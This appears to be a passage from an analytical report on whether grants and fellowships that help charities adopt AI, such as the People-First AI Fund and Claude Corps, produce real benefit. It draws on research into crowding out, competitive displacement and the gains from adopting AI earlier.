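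Results from Ghana were stronger. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) studied Rori, a free AI maths tutor on WhatsApp made by the school network Rising Academies. Oreopoulos and Low put the effect of two sessions a week at about 0.36 standard deviations across 11 schools. The comparison pupils had ordinary maths lessons but did not use Rori during study hall, so the result combines the effects of the AI and of extra maths practice, and practice with a workbook might have produced part of the gain.

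Farming may soon provide a third case. The non-profit Digital Green has built an advice service for farmers called Farmer.Chat. The trial in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* covers 600 villages in Kenya, and another, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 and runs until the end of 2027. Both will measure what farmers produce as well as whether they use the service. Neither trial's registration lists results.

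### Non-profit and for-profit hospitals

Penda and Khan Academy are unusual organisations, and neither study compared them with a for-profit adopter. American hospitals allow a more direct test of whether a mission label predicts behaviour, because non-profit, for-profit and government hospitals do much the same work.

| | Non-profit | For-profit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI to take notes of consultations (2025, adjusted) | 70% | 29% | 45% |
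| Use predictive AI (2024) | 80% | 69% | 44% |
| Check all or most predictive models for bias (2024) | 55% | 83% | 43% |

The first row comes from *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), which covers 2,784 hospitals that use Epic, the largest supplier of patient-record software. The gap between non-profit and for-profit hospitals remains after adjusting for size, region, workload and profit margin. But only about an eighth of the hospitals in the sample are for-profit, and a hospital counts as an adopter if its parent organisation uses the tool anywhere. A single decision by a large chain could therefore change the for-profit figure a lot.

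Predictive AI estimates risks, such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate or miss an appointment. Non-profit hospitals have a smaller lead here, and the figures are not adjusted for hospital size or any other factor. Choice of records software may explain some of the difference. In 2024, 90 per cent of hospitals using the leading records supplier had predictive AI, compared with 50 per cent of other hospitals. Non-profit hospitals were also much more likely to get their models from their records supplier.

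In the last row, non-profit hospitals check their models for bias less often, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a social mission made hospitals more careful about fairness. Again, a few well-organised chains could explain the difference, since a chain can test a model once and report the result for all its hospitals.

So ownership predicts some differences in how hospitals use and check AI, but these don't look much like differences in values. Non-profit hospitals use more AI, while for-profit hospitals check it more. The figures also don't show which group uses AI for better purposes. AI note-taking reduces doctors' paperwork, but whether patients notice a difference depends on what doctors do with the time saved.

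Other evidence from health care gives a different ranking of adopters. Deloitte found that over 60 per cent of American health non-profits and community organisations were experimenting with generative AI but only 1 per cent had scaled it up, while nearly a third of executives at health companies said they were using AI at scale. The executives answered a different survey and may have defined scale more loosely. Still, a large non-profit hospital probably resembles a for-profit one more than it does a community clinic. The People-First AI Fund and Claude Corps both use charitable status to select organisations, which puts the hospital and the clinic in the same category.

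### Pressure to drift

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual move away from its social purpose, usually towards whatever brings in money. An organisation could adopt AI to help its clients and end up using it mostly to please funders or raise revenue.

Hospitals show how strongly money can influence what AI is used for. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals with predictive AI that used it for billing rose from 36 to 61 per cent, faster than any other use. The share using it to recommend treatments rose by about two percentage points. Most American hospitals are non-profits, so even if all the for-profit and public hospitals with predictive AI used it for billing, at least about half of the non-profits with it must have too. The software company in the earlier examples had to choose between billing and diagnosis, but a hospital can do both, and more than nine in ten hospitals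 with predictive AI already used it to predict risks for inpatients.

A hospital can use billing software without drifting from its mission. If the software recovers money that an insurer owed for care already given, the hospital can treat more people who can't pay. The Rural Opportunity Institute's partner schools seem to have done something similar with Medicaid. But if the software only finds a more expensive code for the same visit, the hospital gains what the insurer or the patient loses, and nobody gets better care.

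For charities, the pressure comes more from donors and suppliers. Three of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed said their organisations had built information systems to meet donors' reporting requirements, and these systems don't work together. AI works best with tidy records, so if a charity's tidiest records are its reports to donors, AI may help it most with reporting. Donors' purchasing rules and a lack of expertise also tie some organisations to a few large suppliers. Free credits for one company's model could strengthen that tie.

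Values can also lead organisations to avoid AI. One interviewee's organisation avoids it in recruitment because of bias and privacy, and another rejected ChatGPT because it was not open source. A profit-seeking firm might have gone ahead in both cases. This restraint is perhaps the clearest difference in behaviour that the interviews reveal, but it lowers p1 and conflicts with the programme's aim of increasing adoption.

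All of this is indirect evidence about drift, because drift is a change over time. Ali and colleagues interviewed people once, in spring 2025, when most of the critical uses were still pilots. A charity that turns down a risky use today might accept it in three years, when its rivals for the same grants have cut their costs.

### The case for helping larger firms

Even if mission-driven organisations have better intentions, an ordinary firm might create more benefit from each unit of AI use because it is larger. A useful AI system takes a lot of work to build and very little to run, so the cost per person falls as more people use it. Penda sees about 1,000 patients a day. If adapting a tool like AI Consult cost $100,000, Penda would spend about 27 cents per visit in the first year, while a single clinic with a sixteenth of the patients would spend more than $4.

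Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. Census Bureau figures show that 18 per cent of American firms use it, and that those firms employ 32 per cent of workers. TechInformed cites an estimate of 78 per cent and attributes part of the gap to early adoption by large employers. But weighting the Census Bureau's figure by employment only raises it to 32 per cent, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the surveys.

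The objection is right about cost, but the comparison also depends on how much each person benefits. A patient with no other doctor may gain more from a correct diagnosis than one who could easily have had a second opinion. But ordinary firms benefit their customers too, and a supermarket that uses AI to cut food prices slightly could help more poor families than a food bank. No survey of AI use settles this, because surveys count users and tasks and don't measure how much people benefit.

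Large firms mostly don't need a funder's help to adopt AI. In a hypothetical case, adoption by a large company is worth 100 to society and adoption by a charity is worth 5. If support raises the company's chance of adopting by one percentage point and the charity's by 30, the expected gain is 1 from the company and 1.5 from the charity. Supporting the charity does more good here only because the support is much more likely to change its decision. If support raised the charity's chance by only 10 points, the expected gain would be 0.5, and the company would be the better choice.

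Some mission-driven organisations, such as Akshaya Patra and most big American hospitals, are large enough to spread the cost of a tool over many people, but the budget limit in the People-First AI Fund's 2026 round excludes most organisations that large. Small organisations can get some of the same advantage by sharing tools. Penda has published the full instructions it gives the model, and another clinic can get a demonstration version of the system for $700 plus up to $500 a month, but would have to negotiate for commercial use.

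## Crowding out other funders, budgets and staff

If a programme gives a charity $100,000 and other donors then give it $30,000 less, the charity gains only $70,000, and crowding out (c in the formula for the net effect) is 0.3. If the grant attracts an extra $30,000 from other donors, c is −0.3. If other donors withdraw $120,000, c is 1.2, and the charity ends up $20,000 worse off than it would have been without the grant. Researchers have found signs of all three effects.

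### Other investors

Governments have supported venture capital funds since at least 1958, so there is a lot of research on how private investors respond to them. Bertoni and Quas (2022), in *Government Venture Capital Funds*, explain why private investors might follow a government fund or pull back. A government fund that has already vetted a company saves other investors some work and can make the company look less risky. But a government fund can also outbid private investors.

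*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) found that companies with both government and private venture capital raised more than those with only private money, and much more than those with only government money. Markets with more government funding also had more venture-backed companies and more money per company. Brander and colleagues conclude that government money "largely augments rather than displaces" private money, which implies a c of around zero or less.

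Good companies attract more of every kind of investor, so some of this may be a selection effect. Guerini and Quas (2015), in *Governmental venture capital in Europe*, also object that the study covers only companies that had venture capital, so it can't show whether a company would have found private money without the government's. From a sample of 8,277 European high-tech companies, they matched those that had government money with similar ones that had none. Government money made a company three times as likely to get a first private investment. Matching accounts only for differences recorded in the data, but a second method, designed to account for hidden differences, supported the result.

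The closest case to AI adoption comes from China, where government funds have invested in 9,623 AI firms. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that when a firm received both government and private investment, the government invested first about 71 per cent of the time. The order alone is weak evidence that private investors followed the government, because government funds tend to back younger companies and would often invest first anyway. But private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money had come through another fund. This suggests they were responding more to the government's judgement than to its money. They responded most to government investment in firms that had produced little software and so had less of a track record.

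In China, a government investment may also signal political favour, which a foundation can't offer. For reasons like this, Beraja and colleagues warn against drawing general lessons.

The opposite happened in Canada. Cumming and MacIntosh (2006), in *Crowding out private equity*, studied venture funds that received tax breaks between 1977 and 2001. They found evidence that these funds drove out so much other money that the total supply of venture capital fell, which would mean c was above one. According to Bertoni and Quas, the tax breaks let inefficient funds outbid private ones. A private fund that expects to lose the best deals may not raise money at all. A post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2016) reports very similar results with data up to 2011.

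The amount and timing of government money also matter. Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010), an earlier version of the international study, covered 21,852 companies in 25 countries. Companies that got less than half of their venture capital from government-backed funds were more likely to reach a successful exit than companies with only private investors. Companies that got more than half, but not all, from those funds were less likely to do so, but only in years when private capital was plentiful. This pattern fits the theory that social money achieves least where other money is easy to find, although exits measure success rather than crowding out.

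An impact investor who picks an overlooked AI company and leaves room for other investors might therefore have a c near or below zero. One who outbids everyone for a fashionable start-up could have a c close to one, as could social investors who bid against each other. Cole and colleagues' event study found that conventional investors did not follow impact investors to poorer places, which is a reason not to assume that c is negative.

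A funder could require private investors to match its money. Bai, Bernstein and colleagues found in *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors* that government programmes often do this. The rule guarantees that private money is present, but not that the programme attracted it. It also favours companies that private investors already like, which are the most likely to manage without support.

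### Other donors

Some estimates for charities are much higher. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, in fields such as housing, food and legal services. For every $1,000 a charity received in government grants, private donations fell by $727.

Donors themselves hardly reacted to the grants. If anything, they gave $45 more. But charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost them $772 in donations. Including the savings on fundraising, the charity was $410 better off, so c was about 0.59. Andreoni and Payne suggest that a grant gives managers a good reason to do less fundraising, because they see it as a chore and watchdogs mark charities down for spending heavily on it.

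The sample leaves out charities that never reported any fundraising costs, grants or donations. Charities that spend nothing on fundraising can't cut it, so c is probably lower for charities as a whole. c may also vary by field. In an earlier study, Andreoni and Payne found that a $1,000 grant cut fundraising by $265 at arts organisations and by $54 at social service organisations. A grant to the Nashville Jazz Workshop might therefore crowd out more than a grant to a food bank.

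Estimates from other studies vary widely. De Wit and Bekkers (2017) reviewed earlier estimates in *Government support and charitable donations* and found that about two-thirds pointed to crowding out and one-third to crowding in. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average. In studies of real donations, it was associated with an increase of 6 cents.

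The experiments typically give people a small sum to divide between themselves and a shared cause. When the experimenters first take a larger compulsory contribution, as a kind of tax, people voluntarily give less. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking point out in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* that participants know exactly how much "the government" has contributed and that there are few other donors. Real donors usually know very little about a charity's grants, so they have less reason to respond to them.

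The 64 cents and Andreoni and Payne's 73 cents are close in size but measure different responses. The typical experiment involves no fundraising, so the 64 cents comes entirely from donors giving less. In the tax returns, donors barely responded, and most of the 73 cents came from charities cutting their fundraising.

The 6-cent increase is probably too optimistic. A hurricane brings in both government grants and private donations, so a simple comparison would suggest that one attracts the other. Andreoni and Payne describe an earlier study by Payne in which a simple comparison showed no crowding out, but a method that corrected for this problem put it at around 50 per cent.

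A study of British lottery grants avoids much of the problem and is a better guide to the People-First AI Fund, which also chose among competing applicants. In *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2013) looked at charities with the same score on the lottery's formal criteria. The final choice between them probably had little to do with quality, so it was almost random. Andreoni and colleagues report that, overall, the grants did not crowd out other income and the benefits could last for several years. Smaller charities gained most, surviving longer and attracting more money from elsewhere.

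So c is probably near zero for a competitive grant to a small charity, but 0.6 would not be surprising for a larger charity with a fundraising department. The People-First AI Fund's budget limits allow both kinds of charity. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to raise more private money alongside a grant, or at least to keep up their fundraising. A funder could do this without telling charities how to spend the grant.

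Donors may also care who the funder is. De Wit and colleagues cite an experiment in which business funding crowded out individual donations, perhaps because people suspected that the business would influence the charity. The researchers think donors may see foundation money more favourably. The OpenAI Foundation is a foundation but has a company's name, so donors could react to its funding in either way.

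### The organisation's own budget

A charity can also shift its own money away from AI when it receives a grant. Suppose a housing charity already spends $15,000 a year on AI tools and then receives an unrestricted grant of $195,000, the average in the People-First AI Fund's first round. It charges the tools to the grant and puts the $15,000 it saves towards a caseworker. The charity can truthfully report that the grant paid for AI, although it uses no more AI than before.

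The charity could also charge the caseworker's salary to the grant and use its own money to buy more AI. Its report would then suggest that the grant had no effect on AI use, when in fact the grant had increased it. Tracking what the grant money was spent on gives the wrong answer in both cases. The funder needs to know how much AI the charity uses in total and how much it would have used without the grant.

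This kind of substitution is acceptable when a grant is unrestricted, because the funder has asked the charity to decide what it needs most. If a caseworker would help more people than another software licence, the charity is right to hire one. But the grant's effect on AI adoption is hard to trace, because the charity can spend the money on anything in its budget.

Credits are easier to trace but can still free up cash. If a host such as StriveTogether was already paying for Claude before it joined Claude Corps, free credits may replace that spending.

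For Claude Corps, though, grants of $10,000 to 400 hosts and credits of $2,500 for each of 1,000 fellows come to only $6.5 million, about 4 per cent of the programme's budget. Even if all of this replaced the hosts' own spending, c would be 0.04. The fellows matter more. CodePath pays their salaries, so a host can't turn a fellow into cash, but it can cancel a job it was about to advertise. If one fellow in ten replaced a similar job, that would add about 0.06 to c.

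An evaluator also has to avoid subtracting the same money twice. If the charity would have bought the software anyway, p0 (the chance of adoption without support) already accounts for it. The results of a trial that compares supported and unsupported charities already include the effects of any fall in the supported charities' own budgets or donations. In such a trial, c should include only the effects on everyone else, such as a charity that loses an engineer to a supported one.

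### Scarce staff

When skilled people are scarce, extra money may raise their pay without producing more work. Suppose ten engineers in a region work for charities at $100,000 each, and new grants give the charities another $200,000 to spend on engineers. If two more engineers are available at the same salary, the charities get 20 per cent more work. If nobody else can do the job, the charities may bid salaries up to $120,000 and get the same work as before.

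*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found evidence of this in American research. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. Government spending significantly raised scientists' wages, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to the column *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same increases. This makes it less likely that pay was rising for all engineers.

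Goolsbee estimates that the usual measures of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, which would mean that higher pay for scientists absorbs roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent gain. Firms without government funding also have to pay their scientists more, so they can afford less research.

*Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), by the think tank ITIF, cites a more optimistic World Bank working paper, which found that public funding increases total research spending and encourages firms to spend more themselves. But total spending also rises when firms pay the same scientists more, so higher spending may not mean more research.

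The AI adoption programmes are too small to affect the pay of AI engineers in general. But far fewer engineers understand rural clinics or court records and are willing to work for a charity. If the specialists who join the Agency Fund's grantees would otherwise have helped another charity, that charity loses their help, which offsets some of the grantees' gain.

Claude Corps largely avoids this problem by training newcomers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is spending $150 million to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*, fellows need no degree and can have at most two years of full-time work experience. The programme therefore adds to the supply of people who can do this work instead of competing for those who already can.

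But fellows still need help from experienced staff. If a supervisor spends three hours a week with a fellow, the host gives up about 150 hours of that person's time over the year. Many fellows would otherwise have worked elsewhere, perhaps at charities that can't match a salary of $85,000. When the year ends, some will probably leave for companies, so charities will lose their skills even though society keeps them.

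### What happens to the withdrawn money

The money that others withdraw still exists and may do good elsewhere. A donor who stops giving to a legal aid charity might support a food bank instead. So c should reflect the value of what is lost, not just the number of dollars withdrawn:

c = w × (1 − v)

Here w is the share of the support that other people's withdrawals offset, and v is the good that each withdrawn dollar does in its new use, relative to the good it would have done in the supported organisation. If w is 0.6, c is 0.6 when the withdrawn money does no good, 0.3 when it does half as much good as before, and zero when it does just as much. If the money does more good than before, as it may when a donor moves from a well-funded charity to a neglected one, c is negative.

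This can change an estimate considerably. In Andreoni and Payne's results, a $1,000 grant leaves the charity with $410 more and its donors with $727 more. If the donors give half of their $727 to equally good charities, all charities together gain about $774. If we ignore what the donors gain from spending the rest on themselves, c falls from 0.59 to 0.23.

The same reasoning applies to investors and staff. A conventional investor who is crowded out of a diagnosis company might invest in another clinic, or in billing software. Higher pay benefits the engineers who receive it, but few funders would value it as highly as the same amount spent on legal help for poor families. In the housing charity's case, the value of the freed $15,000 depends on what the caseworker achieves.

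To estimate v, a funder would have to find out where the money went, for example by asking a charity's former donors what they now support or asking grantees what they did with their savings. The answers will be imprecise, but leaving v out means assuming that withdrawn money does no good.

### When the funder sells the AI

Anthropic pays for Claude Corps and also sells Claude. The Next Web argues that host organisations will build their work around Claude and be left with systems tied to Anthropic's products when the fellowship ends. It says sceptics see a distribution strategy behind the philanthropy, and suggests that the programme also helps Anthropic's image before it sells shares to the public.

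The Next Web links this criticism to the phrase "the fox can't guard the henhouse", but Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies used it to make a different point, that AI companies can't regulate themselves or define their own charitable duties. In Gamboa's article, DeVaan also doubts that any AI company will set aside enough profit to support everyone affected by AI.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Gamboa that philanthropy is part of how the founders think the company should be run. She said Anthropic might make choices that seem to conflict with its "pure commercial interests" and would be open about them. Anthropic plans to evaluate the programme after its first year and then decide whether to continue it.

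Sales to the hosts are unlikely to explain the spending. The programme costs about $375,000 per host. If the hosts went on using $2,500 of Claude a year for each former fellow, Anthropic would earn $2.5 million a year and take 60 years to recover its $150 million. Even at ten times that usage, it would take six years, before counting the cost of running the models. A commercial return would have to come mainly from elsewhere, such as StriveTogether's wider network, fellows who introduce Claude to their next employers, or a better reputation.

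The OpenAI Foundation has a less direct interest. It lets grantees choose any AI provider, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI and gains if they choose ChatGPT.

A commercial motive doesn't make a fellow less useful to a charity, but it affects additionality. If charities are valuable customers, Anthropic or a competitor might have offered them cheap AI and training anyway. Once a host has committed to Claude, other AI companies may also stop offering it discounts or help, which would count as crowding out, separate from any sales they lose.

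Dependence on one AI provider becomes expensive later. Suppose a charity has built its client intake around Claude, and moving to another model would take $20,000 of staff time. If a rival charged $5,000 a year less, the savings would take four years to cover the move, so Anthropic could raise its price considerably before the charity left. The end of free credits will be hardest for charities that have already spent their old software budget on something else.

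Hosts own what their fellows build, so they are free to take it to another supplier, but that freedom is of little use if the only person who understands the system has left. Before the year ends, a host could ask its fellow to run the main tools on a rival supplier's model and show a permanent member of staff how to do the same.

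## Displacing rival firms

Suppose a tutoring company starts using AI and gains 10 pupils, all from a rival without AI. The number of pupils being tutored in the town stays the same, but a researcher who compares the two companies will find one up by 10 and the other down by 10, and may report that AI added 20 pupils.

This error can occur whenever a trial's comparison group competes with the firms being supported. It is smaller when the losses fall on firms outside the trial. If the 10 pupils came from ten rivals and only one rival was in the comparison group, the researcher would report a gain of 11, which is nearly right for the company but still wrong for the town. Most competitors were presumably also outside the trial in the experiment with 515 startups, which did not measure rivals' losses.

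In the formula for the net effect, d is the output rivals lose for each unit the adopter gains (1 in the tutoring example). To estimate d, researchers need some markets where no firm gets support. They usually choose the supported markets at random, then randomly choose which firms to support within them. If unsupported firms in those markets do worse than firms in markets without support, the difference is what they lost to supported rivals.

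Economists have used this method to study loans, business training and job counselling. For AI, the results are more useful for judging when rivals lose than how much they lose.

### Loans in China and subsidies in India

Cai and Szeidl (2022), in *Indirect Effects of Access to Finance*, worked with a large Chinese bank that had introduced a collateral-free loan for small firms. They followed 3,173 firms in 78 markets in one city. Each market is like a shopping mall for one broad type of product, such as building materials. In 37 markets, a loan officer visited 80 per cent of the firms every month for a year to explain the loan and help them apply. The officer visited half the firms in 10 markets and none in the other 31.

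The visits raised a firm's sales by roughly 10 per cent. But if the officer visited all of a firm's direct competitors, its sales fell by roughly 9 per cent. A firm's profits rose by about $20,000 from its own visits and fell by about $15,000 from visits to its competitors. So d was about 0.75 for profit and closer to 0.9 for sales, though the estimates are too imprecise to exclude 1.

In a market where the officer visited 80 per cent of firms, these figures imply that sales ended up about 3 per cent higher at the visited firms and about 7 per cent lower at the others. A trial confined to that market would have found a gap of 10 per cent between the two groups, although total sales had grown by only about 1 per cent.

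Customers seem to have gained much more than the firms did. Firms with access to the loan were more likely to renovate, add products and hire better-educated staff. They charged about 5 per cent less, and their customers were more satisfied. Cai and Szeidl estimate that if the visits were extended to every firm in a market, customers would gain about $11,000 a year per firm. The firms would gain about $3,600 each, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

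The customers' gain is less certain than the firms' losses. The estimate depends on a model and on an assumption from other research about how readily shoppers switch between shops. The firms also reported their 2016 prices from memory in 2020. Still, customers must have had some reason to switch. When a rival's customers move to something slightly better, the net benefit is the small difference between what they gain (bM) and what they lose (bR). If a tutoring company wins a pupil from a competent rival, for example, it should count only what the pupil learns beyond what the rival would have taught.

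Rivals can recover some of their losses by copying. Firms the loan officer did not visit were 11 to 15 percentage points more likely to take the loan if others in their market were visited. They seem to have heard about it from neighbours who sold something else, or from competitors further away, but not from the competitors next door. Cai and Szeidl suspect that firms kept quiet to protect their sales. Charities may share what they learn about AI more freely, though less so if they apply to the same funders.

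*Equilibrium Effects of Firm Subsidies* (Rotemberg, 2019) studies displacement across India, which made more firms eligible for its small-firm subsidies in 2006. The newly eligible firms' sales grew by roughly 35 per cent. For products with little international trade, competitors' losses cancelled almost all of this growth, so d was close to 1. Competitors lost little for products with more trade.

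One likely reason is that a firm selling in a world market takes customers from many firms abroad, whose losses don't appear in Indian data. A low d for one country may therefore leave out losses elsewhere. This matters for AI companies that sell software across borders, but it hardly matters for a legal clinic.

Even so, Rotemberg found that the wider eligibility raised India's overall productivity by 1 to 2 per cent, because the newly eligible firms could make unusually good use of extra resources. Displacement can therefore be useful if the growing firms are better than those they displace.

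### Job counselling in France

Job seekers can displace each other, as firms can. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied a French programme for young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. Private agencies gave them intensive counselling, and the government paid the agencies partly by results. In each of 235 areas, the researchers randomly set the share of eligible job seekers offered counselling at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent.

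For every 1,000 people who took the counselling, 36 more found long-term jobs within eight months than in areas where nobody got counselling. The gain appeared to be 57 jobs when they were compared with other job seekers in the same areas, because the programme had made those job seekers less likely to find work. For every 1,000 people counselled, about 2,300 eligible people in the same areas were not, and the estimates imply that 48 of them would have found a job without the programme but did not.

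On these figures, the programme took away 12 more jobs than it created. Crépon and colleagues warn against taking this literally, since the margin of error includes zero, but they could not rule out that the programme had no net benefit. They also had no data on less educated job seekers or people who had been out of work for less time, some of whom may have lost jobs to the graduates. The graduates' advantage had disappeared after a year.

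Losses were largest where jobs were scarce. In depressed areas during the recession, eligible people without counselling were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in areas without the programme. Losses in other places and periods were not significant.

Charities that apply for grants from a foundation's fixed budget are in a similar position to job seekers in a depressed area. If ten charities use AI to write better applications and win ten more grants between them, ten other applicants lose out, and d is 1. The foundation may still do more good if the better applications describe better projects. If they are only better written, the grants go to different charities without doing more good, and the charities that lost will probably start using AI too.

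### Business training in Kenya

The most encouraging result comes from McKenzie and Puerto, in *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs*. They studied 3,537 businesses run by women in 157 rural Kenyan markets, most of them selling goods such as vegetables, grain or dried fish, or services such as hairdressing. In 93 of the markets, they invited about half the women to a free five-day business course. The other 64 markets got no training.

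After three years, the women invited to the course had 18 per cent higher weekly sales and 15 per cent higher profits than women in markets without training. Uninvited women in the same markets as the invited women did about as well as women in markets without training. Total sales were about 14 per cent higher in the markets with training. An 18 per cent rise in the invited women's sales alone would have raised the total by about 10 per cent, so there is no sign here that they took sales from rivals.

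McKenzie and Puerto also looked for losses among people outside their original sample. They found no fall in the number of new businesses and no harm to businesses run by men in the same markets. The results were similar when they excluded markets within 5 kilometres of another market, which makes it less likely that the extra customers came from neighbouring villages.

The course made owners more likely to open at a set time each day, and 9 to 11 percentage points more likely to have introduced a new product, such as garlic, fertiliser or hair oil. Lower prices don't explain the growth. The typical owner also said that between 26 and 50 per cent of her customers ran businesses in the same market, so owners spent some of their extra profit at each other's businesses.

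Whether the course was worth its cost depends heavily on d. The course cost about $200 per woman invited and raised weekly profits by $2.60, so the gain has to last about a year and a half to cover the cost. If rivals had lost 75 cents for each extra dollar of profit, as in China, the gain would have to last about six years.

### Why some markets grew

Demand probably had more room to grow in Kenya. A typical Chinese market had about 82 firms, around 17 of which sold the same main product. A flooring shop that improves its showroom will attract people who were going to buy flooring anyway. In a village where several stalls sell the same few vegetables and keep irregular hours, a reliable stall with something new may sell things that people used to go without.

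New products alone can't be the reason, because the Chinese firms also introduced them, and the loan increased product introductions by more than the Kenyan course did. Cai and Szeidl point instead to local spending. Kenyan owners spent some of their profits at neighbouring stalls, whereas the owner of a Chinese flooring shop has little reason to spend extra profits on a neighbour's bricks.

There is only thin evidence that loans take customers from rivals but training does not. Cai and Szeidl cite two other studies with hints that training hurt rivals. One of these covered only 17 Mexican villages, and McKenzie and Puerto say it found no significant effect on rivals. In Kenya, too, women who were not invited to training had somewhat lower weekly sales after one year, though the result was barely significant and disappeared by the third year.

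Whether customers already have a similar supplier probably matters more. A diagnosis company that competes with three others for the same hospital contracts could easily have a d of 0.75 or more.

The value of d should be close to zero when AI improves a firm's service to its existing clients. If AI Consult helps a clinical officer at Penda Health correct a mistake, no other clinic loses a patient. Displacement would begin only if Penda's better care drew patients away from other clinics.

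### Which rival loses

The value of d says nothing about whether the lost output was any good, which is why the formula multiplies it by bR. Suppose an adopter's extra output is worth 8 to society. The net gain depends on who, if anyone, would otherwise have served the same people:

| Who would have served them | Example | Value lost (d × bR) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good rival | A charity with an AI tutor wins pupils from another charity that teaches just as well | 8 | 0 |
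| A harmful rival | A debt charity's AI adviser wins clients from a lender that uses AI to find people likely to miss payments | −5 | 13 |
| Nobody | A clinic uses AI to see more patients in a district with no other clinic | 0 | 8 |

The funder supports the debt charity partly to take customers from the lender, because those clients avoid an expensive loan as well as getting good advice.

A funder that believes in its grantees may be too quick to call their rivals harmful. A company does not belong in the same row as the lender just because it seeks a profit. If a commercial tutor teaches as well as the charity and charges fees that families can afford, the charity achieves very little by taking its pupils. Most rivals are probably somewhat worse or somewhat better than the supported organisation, so the net gain from displacing them is the difference in quality.

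Displacement also depends on what the rival does next. If the charity that lost pupils had a waiting list, it can fill the places the same week and teach as many children as before, so d is zero even though pupils moved. Displacement is therefore less of a worry among oversubscribed legal aid clinics than among software companies looking for customers.

The lender can also replace the borrowers it loses. If its AI quickly finds another borrower, the debt charity has protected one person, but the lender harms someone else instead. The net gain is then 8 instead of 13. A funder would need evidence that the lender had made fewer loans before claiming the larger figure.

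The simplest way to estimate d is to ask new clients what they would have done without the organisation. Some will not know, and others may give the answer they think the charity wants. But if 70 out of 100 new pupils had a tutor before, a funder can't reasonably assume the programme reached children without tutors. The next step would be to ask those tutors whether they filled the empty places.

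### The share and the amount of harmful use

Helping beneficial organisations adopt AI does not by itself stop harmful ones from using it, because an AI company can sell the same model to both. Suppose a city's debt charities use 20 units of AI in total and its predatory lenders use another 20. If a programme raises the charities' use to 60, their share rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but the lenders still use 20 units and may be making as many bad loans as before.

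The share of AI use that is harmful can fall even while the amount of harmful use grows. If the charities' use rises from 20 to 90 and the lenders' from 20 to 30, harmful use grows by 50 per cent but falls from half of the total to a quarter. The share is therefore a poor measure for a funder, whether the aim is for AI to do more good or less harm. The first aim depends on the charities' increase from 20 to 90, and the second on the lenders' increase from 20 to 30.

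Limited computing capacity could change this. Every answer from an AI model uses time on a chip, so if all the chips are busy, extra use by a charity leaves less for everyone else. Suppose a supplier can run 100 units of computing a day and sells all of them, including 20 to predatory lenders. If charities then take 10 units and the existing customers cut back in proportion, the lenders lose 2.

They would probably lose less than that. When capacity is short, a supplier can raise its prices, and customers who can't or won't pay more give up first. A lender that earns a lot from each borrower would keep paying, while another charity might drop out. The effect would also fade as the supplier added chips.

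The programmes are too small, compared with the industry's spending on data centres, to cause such a shortage of computing capacity. If capacity did become very tight, the supplier's decisions about whom to serve would matter far more than a funder's grants. An AI company can refuse to serve predatory lenders even when it has spare capacity, and that would directly reduce harmful use, at least until the lenders found another supplier.

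## Adopting sooner and changing what gets built

A charity that would have adopted AI next year still benefits if a programme helps it adopt this year. The formula for the net effect leaves out this benefit, along with any influence early adopters have on AI product developers or on organisations that might copy them.

### The area between two adoption curves

On a chart of AI adoption over time, the curve for supported organisations rises first, and the curve for the same organisations without support follows. The area between the curves represents the extra AI use that the programme caused. If every organisation would have adopted eventually, the benefit is:

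Gain from earlier adoption = N × T × b

N is the number of organisations, T is the average number of years by which support brings adoption forward, and b is the benefit one adopter produces in a year.

Suppose a programme helps 400 organisations adopt AI nine months early, and each then produces 100 units of benefit a year. The programme's one-time gain is 400 × 0.75 × 100 = 30,000 units. A funder who counted everything these organisations did with AI over five years would claim 200,000 units, but the organisations would have produced 170,000 of those without the programme.

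The total is larger if some organisations would otherwise have waited longer to adopt AI. If 40 of the 400 would still not be using AI after five years, support adds 500 units at each of them and 75 at each of the other 360, for a total of 47,000. Those 40 organisations, a tenth of the group, account for more than two-fifths of the gain, but they may also be the most likely to stop using AI when the support ends.

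The result of an evaluation can depend on when it is done. In the original example, an evaluator who checked after six months would find that all the supported organisations had adopted AI and that none would have done so without support. After a year, the evaluator would find that support had made no difference to whether they had adopted it.

Dividing a gap in adoption by the yearly rise in adoption converts the gap into time. If adoption among charities is rising by 20 percentage points a year, roughly the recent pace among smaller British firms, a programme that puts its charities 15 points ahead gains them about nine months.

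### Falling prices

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that many organisations may not need help paying for it for long. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

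The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary a lot with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

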